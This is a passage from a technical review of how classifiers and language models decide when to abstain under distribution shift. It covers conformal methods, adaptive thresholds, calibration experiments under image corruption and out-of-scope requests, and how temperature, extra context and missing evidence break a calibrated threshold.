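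Suppose renewing a drug is safe exactly when a patient's kidney reading lies within some range, but nobody knows the range. Past patients had readings from 60 to 90, and all of them could renew safely. Any range that fits these cases includes a reading of 75, so the classifiers all label it safe and the system answers. The ranges 20 to 95 and 50 to 95 both fit the past cases, but only the first includes a reading of 30. If many new patients have readings near 30, the algorithm will find a pair of ranges like these and abstain.

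Errors stay low because the correct rule belongs to the family and matches every old case. If the first classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the new queries, the correct rule would be a rival, and the search would have continued. Wrongful abstentions are also rare, because the algorithm never abstains on an old case and ordinary new queries resemble the old ones. The search takes fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a share ε of the new queries.

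The limit on errors is a share of all new queries, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of them and gives wrong answers to 5% of the total, its selective error (the share of its answers that are wrong) is 25%. The algorithm can also fail on a small group of novel queries. If the share of patients with readings near 30 is below ε, it may stop before it finds the rival and answer wrongly for all of them.

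Another obstacle is the amount of data required. Even for a rule that only checks whether a value falls within a single range, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula requires about 78,000 labelled cases and as many new queries. That much data guarantees, with 95% confidence, that wrong answers make up at most 10% of the new queries and that the system abstains on at most 5% of ordinary ones. Halving these limits takes roughly four times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this rate of growth in the worst case. The formula also requires more data for more flexible families of classifiers, and the amount would be impractical for a large neural network.

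The guarantee also assumes that the right answer to each query has not changed and that some classifier in the family is correct on every query. If the best one errs on a share η of cases, errors and abstentions can reach the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. The only limit on abstentions on the new queries is the total variation distance, which earlier limited the rise in errors. If the queries are completely new, the system may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that abstentions can fall more heavily on groups underrepresented in the training data, and they advise against using the method where better data could solve the problem.

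Testable learning, which Adam Klivans and colleagues have studied for shifted data, makes a single decision about the whole batch. The learner either produces a classifier with low error on the new distribution or rejects that distribution, and it must not reject one that matches the old distribution. This suits an operator deciding whether to launch in a new hospital, but is less suitable for a running service, where a few strange queries could make the learner reject a batch of mostly ordinary ones.

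*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the search for rivals to agents that act over many steps. The agent stops as soon as one of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with an expert's recorded actions, would do something different. To choose the rivals, the method needs records of situations the expert met in the new environment, so someone competent must already have been there. It does not need records of what the expert did. For a self-driving car, the records might be dashcam videos from a new city.

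### Queries that arrive one at a time

Most assistants must answer each query as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) studied a stream of ordinary queries into which an adversary can insert any number of strange ones. The system is penalized for any wrong answer and for abstaining on ordinary queries, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. It learns the right answer after each query. Earlier work on this problem had required the system to know the distribution of ordinary queries in advance.

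They removed this requirement, at least for an adversary that plans its insertions before the stream begins. One version of their algorithm limits both wrong answers and wrongful abstentions to the order of T^(3/4) over T queries, ignoring factors that depend on the family of rules and on log T. Both rates therefore fall towards zero as the stream gets longer.

They also proved that a system cannot make both numbers very small. Even for some very simple families of rules, and for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions. The case α = 0 matters most when errors do serious harm: if a system keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 over the whole stream, an adversary can force it to abstain on at least T/2 ordinary queries. This is a worst case, and real queries may be easier to handle, but it means that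 no general method can guarantee both almost no mistakes and few wrongful abstentions.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

If the operator learns the right answers soon after the system responds, the threshold can follow the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal sets by changing the permitted rate of misses after each query:

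αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target rate of misses, αₜ is the rate used to build the set for query t, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. A lower αₜ produces larger sets.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, a set that contains the right answer (a hit) raises αₜ by 0.0005, and a miss lowers it by 0.0045. Starting from 0.1, a hit, two misses and another hit take αₜ to 0.1005, 0.0960, 0.0915 and 0.0920. Nine hits offset one miss, so αₜ holds steady only when one set in ten misses.

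The long-run guarantee follows from this balance. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Because αₜ can never stray far, its rises after hits and falls after misses must nearly cancel over time. For these settings, the average miss rate over T queries differs from 10% by at most 181/T. This bound holds for any sequence of queries, even one chosen by an adversary.

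But 181/T is more than 1 for the first 180 queries, so the guarantee places no limit on the error rate over them, and the margin falls to one percentage point only after 18,100 queries. A shift can cause the same delay. Suppose αₜ is 0.1 when a new kind of query arrives, for which every set misses the correct answer unless it includes all possible answers. The method needs 23 misses in a row to push αₜ below 0. If the operator checks only a tenth of the answers, as Doctronic will in the second phase of its pilot, the method would miss about 230 times before it fully corrected. A step size of 0.05 would cut the 23 misses to three, but Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps make the method swing between sets that are too large and too small.

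They tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility and showed results for four stocks on which fixed conformal intervals had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed close to the 90% target throughout. However, each point in these results averages 500 trading days, about two years, so two bad weeks at the start of the crisis would barely show. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance, but these bounds also apply only to averages over a period.

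*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a version for language models that abstain. Before each question, the system draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates. Users see only the answer the system gives, and they mark it as right or wrong. Any other threshold below the answer's confidence score would have led to the same answer, so the method applies the mark to all of them. It then makes the thresholds that performed well more likely to be drawn again.

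One test of the new method used GPT-5.4 on a stream that moved from TriviaQA's trivia questions to Natural Questions, a harder set based on Google searches. The target was a selective error of 10%. Right after the change, error rose sharply for a simpler method that learned only about the threshold it had drawn, while the new method kept the error under control.

In longer streams of 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the selective error over the whole stream was 7.2% when the last 20% of the questions came from Natural Questions and 11.1% when the last 80% did. It reached 13.8% when the two sets were mixed throughout and 80% of the questions came from Natural Questions. Across the different mixes, the error was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. So when the system met its target, it did so because its low error on the easier TriviaQA questions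 offset its error on Natural Questions, which was up to twice the target.

The theorem covers only the stream as a whole, so none of this contradicts it. Even after 60,000 questions, the bound at 95% confidence allows the selective error to exceed the target by about five percentage points if the system answers everything, and by more if it abstains often. The feedback was also imperfect, because it came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, whose judgments of the answers agreed with human ones in about 92% of cases on Natural Questions. The 8% disagreement is nearly as large as the error rate the method was meant to control.

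### Asking for help when a mistake is irreversible

A good long-run average is not enough if one mistake can be fatal. If each of 1,000 decisions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of avoiding it every time is only about 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies these chances instead of averaging them. In the paper, an agent can act on its own or ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

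They first prove that this is impossible in general. If situations fall into many separate regions, and knowing the safe action in one reveals nothing about the others, an agent that rarely asks will have no information about most regions and must guess there. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

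The goal is achievable under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods. The second, called local generalization, is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the added risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, and asks the mentor for help occasionally at random and whenever its situation is too far from every case in which the mentor took the action it is considering. This last rule makes the agent abstain when a situation is unfamiliar, so it can stop an agent that is confidently wrong, which a confidence threshold cannot do.

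Local generalization depends on how the system measures distance. Advice for a patient aged 60 is usually safe for one aged 61, but two messages that differ only in the word "pregnant" may need opposite answers. If the measure places those messages close together, local generalization fails unless the assumption allows risk to rise very steeply with distance. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, who may never have seen the new situation either. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, avoiding that application may be better.

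The number of requests for help is also a problem. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over T decisions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, this gives 100,000 requests when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10. Lin and colleagues note that common numerical summaries of text use at least 384 numbers. With n = 384, the bound is about 99% of all decisions, so the theorem would guarantee a language model almost no independence from its mentor.

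## Experiments with image and text classifiers

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions that new queries may violate. To measure how much damage a violation does, researchers change a trained classifier's inputs by a known amount and compare its confidence with the correct answers, which they still have.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this kind. They distorted images from two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, the classifiers became less accurate and their confidence less well calibrated.

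One of the repairs they tested was temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₖ/T), summed over all classes k.

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence through a single number, T, which is usually 1. A higher T pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence. Engineers choose the T that best fits a calibration set. This worked well on undistorted images, but the calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In another test, most methods gave high confidence to images of letters, although the networks had learned only digits.

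Six years later, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues checked these findings on more natural changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Ensembles helped again, and so did starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images).

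They also found that temperature scaling became more robust when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. But it often made calibration worse on ordinary images and often hurt ensembles.

### The gap to an ideal ranking

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a system decide which queries to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with an ideal version that gives the same answers but ranks every right one above every wrong one. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the ideal version makes no errors as long as it answers at most 80% of queries. If it answers a larger share c, its accuracy is 0.8/c, or 89% when c is 90%. The gap between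 the two is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy when both answer the same share of queries.

Temperature scaling does little to close this gap. With two classes, it can't change the ranking, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by the same T preserves their order. With more classes, it can. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and another gets 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.55, so the second image ranks higher. Such swaps make little difference in practice. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three networks tested but left the gap largely unchanged. For a system with a fixed threshold, temperature scaling therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold. Ensembles of five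 networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging can reorder the answers.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap under shift with CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 photos corrupted at five severity levels. The gap widened as the corruption got worse. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Shift contributed significantly to the gap there too.

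Some of this widening is automatic, because a less accurate classifier has more errors that it can rank above correct answers. If a classifier with accuracy a ranks its answers at random, its gap, averaged over all shares of inputs answered, is −a ln a, which is 0.15 at 84% accuracy and 0.37 at 34%. Dividing the actual average gap by this number gives a fairer measure, the normalised gap, which is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one.

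### When dropping the least confident answers stops helping

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, and most of the others from everyday photos. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder for four sets of satellite and aerial images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. The table gives averages over all 16 encoders under cloud. The normalised gap is approximate because it is calculated from the other two columns.

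| Cloud level | Accuracy | Average gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The ranking became much worse, though it was still better than random. Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when a system dropped the least confident 10% of its answers. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption increased. It turned slightly negative for one encoder under cloud and for three under sensor noise, so the answers the system dropped were right more often than those it kept.

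The near-zero gain is weak evidence of a poor ranking, because even an ideal ranking would gain very little at 15% accuracy. Dropping 10% of the answers, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy only to 16.7%. The normalised gap is more informative, and it also shows a large decline.

Confidence also stays too high when images are corrupted, which is a problem for a system with a fixed threshold. Expected calibration error averaged about 0.04 without corruption. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders, almost always because they were overconfident. Cloud at that level covers nearly the whole image, so the system should abstain.

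Under every type and level of corruption, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photos, although the two groups were about equally well calibrated on clean images. Corruption also changed the satellite and aerial encoders' internal representations less. This may explain their overconfidence, since the classifier on top of the encoder would receive similar input for clean and corrupted images and so produce similar confidence. The evidence for this is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its representations changed little, but it was the least overconfident under these tests.

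The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relationship to their ranking at cloud level 3 (a rank correlation of 0.07), so an operator could not have avoided the problem by choosing the one best calibrated on clean images.

The usual fixes didn't solve the problem either. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling left the average calibration error of the satellite and aerial group at 0.40. Ensembles helped somewhat, but they combined five simple classifiers on the same encoder, so their members varied less than the separately trained networks that Ovadia and colleagues used. A method based on Gaussian processes roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

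### Requests that fit no category

Priye and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text, using CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier sorts requests into 150 categories by what the user wants, but some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the categories. The target was at least 90% accuracy on the requests the system answered.

When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old threshold were right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, that accuracy means an average loss of about 1.5 points per answer.

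This is a label shift, so reweighting the old cases can correct for it. With the exact weights, 93.5% of the answers were right, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. A perfect system would have answered at most 70%, since it should decline every out-of-scope request. The 24.5-point gap between that limit and the actual rate comes from imperfect ranking and the caution that certification requires.

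In practice an operator would have to estimate the weights. With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right. Under the same nine-to-one penalty for wrong answers, each answer loses about 0.3 points on average, whereas with exact weights each gains about 0.35, so the error in the weights made answering worse than abstaining.

Priye and colleagues also simulated an outcome shift by turning a fraction of the confident right answers into wrong ones. Because the requests stayed the same, reweighting them could not help, and the system needed fresh labels (newly checked answers). When they changed 5% of these answers, recalibration on fresh labels brought accuracy among answered requests back to 91.3%, but the answered share fell to 51.7%. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed the certification test, and the system abstained on everything.

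This is probably because the new errors were among the most confident answers, which raising the threshold doesn't remove. If about 5% of those answers are wrong at any threshold, these errors use up half of the 10% error allowance, and the system has to reject many other answers to stay within the rest. If 10% are wrong, they use up the whole allowance. An operator who knew which answers had changed, such as those about one drug's maximum dose, could block only those.

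But the operator first has to notice the change. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that obtained the right answer for 5% of the traffic and checked for problems at 40 points. When 2.5% of the confident right answers had become wrong, the monitor detected the shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Small increases in errors are hard to detect in small samples. Among 100 checked answers, a rise of 2.5 percentage points adds two or three errors, about as much as the count varies by chance.

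The calibration data in these tests included some out-of-scope requests. *VX-One* (2026) examines a harder case, in which network traffic classifiers meet a family of attacks that the researchers left out of training. In five of seven tests on one dataset, the median confidence on the unseen attacks was at least 0.999, so most of them would have passed even a threshold of 0.99. The classifiers most often labelled the attacks as harmless traffic. Some less confident models abstained correctly, but no single threshold worked across the tests.

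### Scores that compare a query with past cases

A better confidence score can recover some of what shift takes away. Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, which implies that the best score for a query x is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c is the density of queries that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. Nobody knows these densities, so one of their methods estimates the ratio from distances. A query scores higher if it is close to training cases that the classifier got right and far from those it got wrong. They add this to the difference between the two largest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities (at T = 1).

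They tested the scores on ImageNet and on variants of it that include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photos. The image classifiers included a version of CLIP, which matches images with text, and EVA, a conventional image classifier. They also tested the scores with a text classifier on Amazon reviews. The table gives the normalised gap, where lower is better.

| Confidence score | CLIP, ImageNet and six variants | EVA, ImageNet and three variants | Amazon reviews, shifted |
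|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Logit difference | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Logit difference plus distances | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

For CLIP, the combined score cut the gap by more than half. Most of that improvement came from the logit difference, which doesn't require past cases. The distances helped less, and only because the method separated past successes from past failures. Plain distance to the nearest training images gave a gap of 0.474, worse than the top probability, presumably because many unusual images are easy to classify. On the Amazon reviews, none of the scores made much difference.

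The combined method needs labelled cases, but not many. With 1% of ImageNet's labelled images, it still did slightly better than the logit difference alone, and with 0.1% the two were about equal.

These results show better ranking, but they don't show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary photos would keep the error rate under its limit on sketches, because the normalised gap averages over every possible answered share. The test sets also mixed ordinary images with shifted ones, so a score could do well partly by ranking the ordinary images higher. An operator would still need some labelled sketches to set the threshold.

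Uncertainty estimates can also rank errors correctly after a shift that makes their values wrong. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, ensembles still ranked their errors correctly, but their intervals were too narrow. In such a case, setting a new threshold with fresh labels could fix most of the problem. The same benchmark included a weighted conformal method that abstains when too few past cases resemble the new one. Under the hardest shifts, it abstained on 85% of cases on average. Across the cases it answered, its intervals contained the true value close to the target 95% of the time, but for concrete they did so only 67% of the time. It abstained just as often with exact weights, so the cause was a lack of similar past cases rather than errors in estimating the weights.

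### From severity to frequency

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing while keeping the classifier and the right answers the same, so they can attribute a rise in errors to that change and measure how errors increase with its severity. But they also choose the severity, which may not match what a system encounters in use. Lehmann and colleagues note that their simulated corruptions only approximate real ones. They cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and period, on which the performance of satellite-image models fell by roughly 15% to 20%. Under their simulated cloud at level 3, accuracy fell by about 60%, from 84% to 34%.

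Expected harm depends on how often a shift occurs as much as on how severe it is. Suppose an assistant's selective error is normally 10% and rises to 24.7%, as in the test with 30% out-of-scope requests, during a certain shift. If the shift lasts one week a year and the number of answers per week stays constant, the annual error rate is 10.3%. If it lasts six months, the rate is about 17%. The 24.7% comes from the experiments, but the length of the shift has to come from records of systems in use.

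## Experiments that carry a language model's threshold to new conditions

A language model's confidence score depends on the question, the model's settings, the text around the question and the material supplied with it. Operators change all of these. In several experiments, researchers set a threshold in one condition and measured what happened when they used it in another.

### When only the questions change

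*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline. The study used two small language models that solve maths problems step by step. After each token, a probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the model stops and abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold. The researchers used held-out problems to set each threshold so that the model would abstain on a chosen share of problems, then applied it to new ones. The actual share differed from the chosen share by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

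That result concerns how often the model abstains, not how often its answers are wrong, and the difference matters once the problems get harder. Davidov and colleagues also trained the probe on grade-school problems from GSM8K and tested it on competition problems from OlympiadBench. At each abstention rate, the model's accuracy on the problems it answered was close to its accuracy with a probe trained on competition problems, so the probe's ranking carried over well.

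However, a good ranking could not preserve the error rate. On grade-school problems, both models got 92% of their answers right when they abstained on 10% of problems. On competition problems, one model got 91% of its answers right and the other 64%, even when they abstained on 90% of problems and the probe had been trained on competition problems. An operator who had promised an error rate of at most 8% would have to abstain on more than 90% of competition problems to meet it.

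### New subjects

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem for question answering in 2020, using questions from outside the model's training domain. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* that abstention based on the model's output probabilities failed on such questions, and that Kamath et al. proposed a separate calibrator to decide when to abstain.

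Lin and colleagues instead adapt the conformal method. They reweight past questions by their similarity to the new subject, in five steps.

1. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts every old and new question into 384 numbers.
2. A domain classifier learns from these lists to estimate p, the probability that a question comes from the new subject, as in the airfoil test.
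3. Each old question gets the weight p/(1 − p), multiplied by the number of old questions divided by the number of new ones.
4. The new question gets a fixed weight λ in place of its own.
5. The method then finds the cut-off as ordinary weighted conformal prediction does, by adding up the weights of the sorted misfits until they reach 90% of the total, including λ.

Suppose an operator has 100 old questions with known answers. Ninety are unlike the new subject and get a weight of 0.5 each, while ten resemble it and get 5 each. Those weights add up to 95, and λ = 5 brings the total to 100. If the ten similar questions have the ten highest misfits, the running total is 45 after the first ninety and reaches 90 at the ninth of the ten. The cut-off is therefore the 99th misfit, whereas the standard method would use the 91st. The sets grow because the ten relevant questions, on which the model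 did badly, now carry half the total weight.

Step 4, the regularisation, prevents the problem described earlier, in which a new question's own weight is so large that its set includes every possible answer. Lin and colleagues' theory requires λ to be at least as large as the largest old weight, and setting it equal to that weight worked best in their tests. Smaller values could leave set coverage too low under large shifts, and larger ones made the sets much bigger.

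This still requires relevant past cases. Lin and colleagues prove that when λ equals the largest weight, its share of the total lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/(√n + 1), where n is the effective sample size. For a 90% target, the sets include every answer whenever that share exceeds 10%, which always happens when n is below 9 and never when n is above 81.

The regularisation also gives every question from the new subject the same cut-off, so the method no longer singles out the strangest ones for abstention.

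Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open models, using six-option questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. Under the standard method, set coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and median coverage was below 90% for several models. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls less common, with only modestly larger sets. The results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier.

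Lin and colleagues point out that the method helped most where the standard method fell furthest short and changed little where coverage was already adequate. This is an encouraging sign that it detected the shift, but just making every set bigger would produce some of the same pattern, because coverage that is already high has less room to rise. The guarantee also still depends on the distance between the old and new misfits, which, as explained earlier, nobody can estimate without new answers.

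### New settings

Changing a model's settings can damage a threshold more than changing the subject of the questions, and the change can't be detected from the questions themselves. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters in twelve settings, which combined four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of quantization, or numerical precision. They treated 4-bit precision at a temperature of 0.5 as the setting in use, and tried calibrating for it in each of the twelve settings.

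The coverage figures given earlier came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The table repeats them and adds set sizes and results for two other ways of calibrating. The figures are averages over the eight models, and the target coverage was 90%.

| Calibration | Set coverage | Options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting as in use | 90.2% | 7.1 |
| Different setting, average | 63.9% | 4.0 |
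| Different setting, worst | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| All twelve settings pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 |
| Most cautious of the twelve cut-offs | 92% | 7.5 |

With the right calibration, the sets were so large that a system answering only when one option remained would have abstained on most questions, which was appropriate because these models are weak on this test. With the wrong calibration, the sets shrank, and such a system would probably have answered more often.

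A lower temperature narrows the sets because it concentrates probability on the most likely options. For example, a model might give four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 multiplies every logit by four, which raises each probability to the fourth power before rescaling them to add up to 100%. The results are about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%.

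If calibration at the higher temperature produced a rule to keep every option with at least 25%, the set holds two options at that temperature and the system abstains. At the lower temperature, the set holds only the first option, so the system answers. If the second option is right, the set no longer includes the right answer. An ordinary confidence threshold has the same problem. With a threshold of 70%, the system abstains when the first option has 40% at the higher temperature and answers when it has 72% at the lower one, although that option is no more likely to be right.

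The effect can also go the other way. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the model's first choice and lowers the combined probability of the others. If the first choice is right less than 90% of the time, a 90% set has to include some right answers that the model ranked lower, and a lower temperature tends to remove those. If the first choice is right more than 90% of the time, the first choices alone are enough to meet the target, and a lower temperature helps them clear the cut-off.

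This reasoning fits Doula and Mühlhäuser's results, though they don't offer a theory that predicts the direction. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes very accurately. Its set coverage rose from 90.8% with the right calibration to an average of 94.6% with the wrong calibrations.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments provide less evidence about quantization. Nine of the eleven mismatched settings had a different temperature from the system in use, so the averages mostly reflect temperature. They conclude that aggressive quantization can make the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

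The operator can fix this without collecting new questions by rerunning the old ones in the new setting. Their correct answers haven't changed, so the results form a valid calibration set. If the setting may vary in use, the operator can calibrate in each one and apply the most cautious cut-off, which kept average coverage above the target but made the prediction sets slightly larger. Pooling the cases from all the settings didn't work, because it maintains coverage only on average across settings. An operator with access to the logits could also calculate the confidence score at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the model uses to write its answers.

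### New context

In some systems, several language models read each other's answers before settling on their own. Hu and Su imitated this with the made-up conversations described earlier. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from science exams and from a set that invites common misconceptions.

When the other answers shown to a model all gave the same wrong option, average set coverage for the individual models fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, the right answer dropped out of the set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%. Coverage rose to about 94% both when the other answers were all correct and when they were mixed. With a 95% target, unanimous wrong answers lowered coverage by 8.6 points, about half as much as with a 90% target. With a 99% target, there was almost no loss, but only because the sets included nearly every option.

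For the four models combined into one system, the fall from 87% to 47% described earlier occurred among questions whose right answer had barely made it into the set. A modest drop in probability pushes such an answer out, while a right answer in which the model is very confident can lose much more probability before it leaves the set.

The models' behaviour when answering alone was a poor predictor of which ones would fail. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B initially gave the right answer almost the same average probability, about 0.75 and 0.74. When the models were shown unanimous wrong answers, and each had its own threshold, coverage was 61% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most confident of those tested when it answered alone, but its coverage fell to 63%. How often a model switched to the wrong answer on one task was a better but imperfect predictor of its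 coverage on another, with a median rank correlation of −0.49 across pairs of tasks.

Hu and Su also examined the rule of answering only when one option remains, using questions on which the combined system's first choice had changed from right to wrong. The system gave the wrong answer instead of abstaining on 12% of these, though this figure is based on only about 64 questions per test. The share was 71% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

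Reweighting by question can't fix this, because the questions haven't changed and each gets a weight of one. Recalibration works if the old questions come with the same kind of context as the new ones. It brought average coverage back to 90%, and coverage of the low-confidence group to 84%. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system answered only 3.6% of questions on its own, compared with 44.6% when the models worked alone, so it was nearly useless without a person to take over the rest.

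Recalibrating on an ordinary mix of conversations would take less effort, but it would hide the problem. If the other models are usually right, average coverage may look good even though coverage stays far below the target when they all agree on a wrong answer. Such cases may be more common on novel questions, since models trained on similar data could share a misconception.

### Less evidence

A system may also have to answer a familiar kind of question with less information. Ortiz tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model that accepts images, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw 15 to 18 frames from each video and then only six. It stated its confidence with each answer, and the system abstained when that confidence fell below a threshold.

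| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Answered share at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective error at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When the model lost about two thirds of the frames, its accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, evidently because many questions didn't need the missing frames. Its stated confidence fell by about three points. Ortiz regards so small a fall as a failure, given how many frames were lost, but calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, and the two fell by similar amounts. The threshold also worked as an operator would want, because the system answered fewer questions and its selective error stayed the same. However, with only 15 errors among 161 answers, the true selective error on six frames could plausibly be anywhere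 from about 5% to 15%.

Ortiz's results for token probabilities support the criticism better. In a separate test, the model answered with a single letter, and Ortiz used the probability of the most likely letter as the confidence score. When the six frames came only from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames only from the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and average confidence was 0.872. The gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled in both cases.

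These two conditions resemble giving an AI medical assistant only part of a patient's record. The missing part may contain the decisive fact, and the rest of the record may give no sign that it is missing. Sampling frames evenly across a video is a milder test, because neighbouring frames often show much the same thing.

### Which repairs apply

The experiments differ in what changed, and therefore in which old information remains useful.

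| Change | Kind of shift | Effect on the old threshold | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject (Lin and colleagues) | Mainly covariate shift | Set coverage often below 90% | Reweight old questions, if enough resemble the new ones |
| Temperature and precision (Doula and Mühlhäuser) | Score shift | Set coverage from 90.2% to 63.9% on average | Rerun old questions in the new setting |
| Unanimous wrong answers from other models (Hu and Su) | Score shift, with lower accuracy | Set coverage from 90% to 74% | Rerun old questions with similar context, and accept more abstention |
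| Fewer video frames (Ortiz) | Outcome shift, since the same question is now harder to answer | Selective error about the same, fewer answers | Rerun old questions with less evidence if the error rises |

All four repairs reuse old questions with known answers, so they are much cheaper than collecting new cases, which for a medical assistant would mean asking clinicians to check more answers. An operator can rerun the whole calibration set before changing a temperature, adding a second model or accepting incomplete records. But if a supplier alters the settings without notice, the operator won't know to rerun it, and the old threshold will stay in place.

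A new subject is harder because the old questions may not resemble the new ones at all. Reweighting the old questions then helps little, and the operator needs new questions with known answers. If those answers arrive soon after the system responds, online conformal abstention can use them to adjust the threshold, though the system will make some mistakes first.

These effects may not be the same size in current systems. Most of the models were small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. Except for the maths problems, the main tests offered a fixed list of possible answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser chose such tasks because the same options can be compared across settings. With a fixed list, the conformal method can always include the right answer by returning every option, which it can't do when a patient asks an open question and the model writes several paragraphs in reply.

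The temperature calculation also requires token probabilities. Operators who can't see them often have to rely on the confidence percentage in the model's answer, and there is no formula for predicting how it will change with the settings.

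## Frontier models' confidence on difficult and unsolved questions

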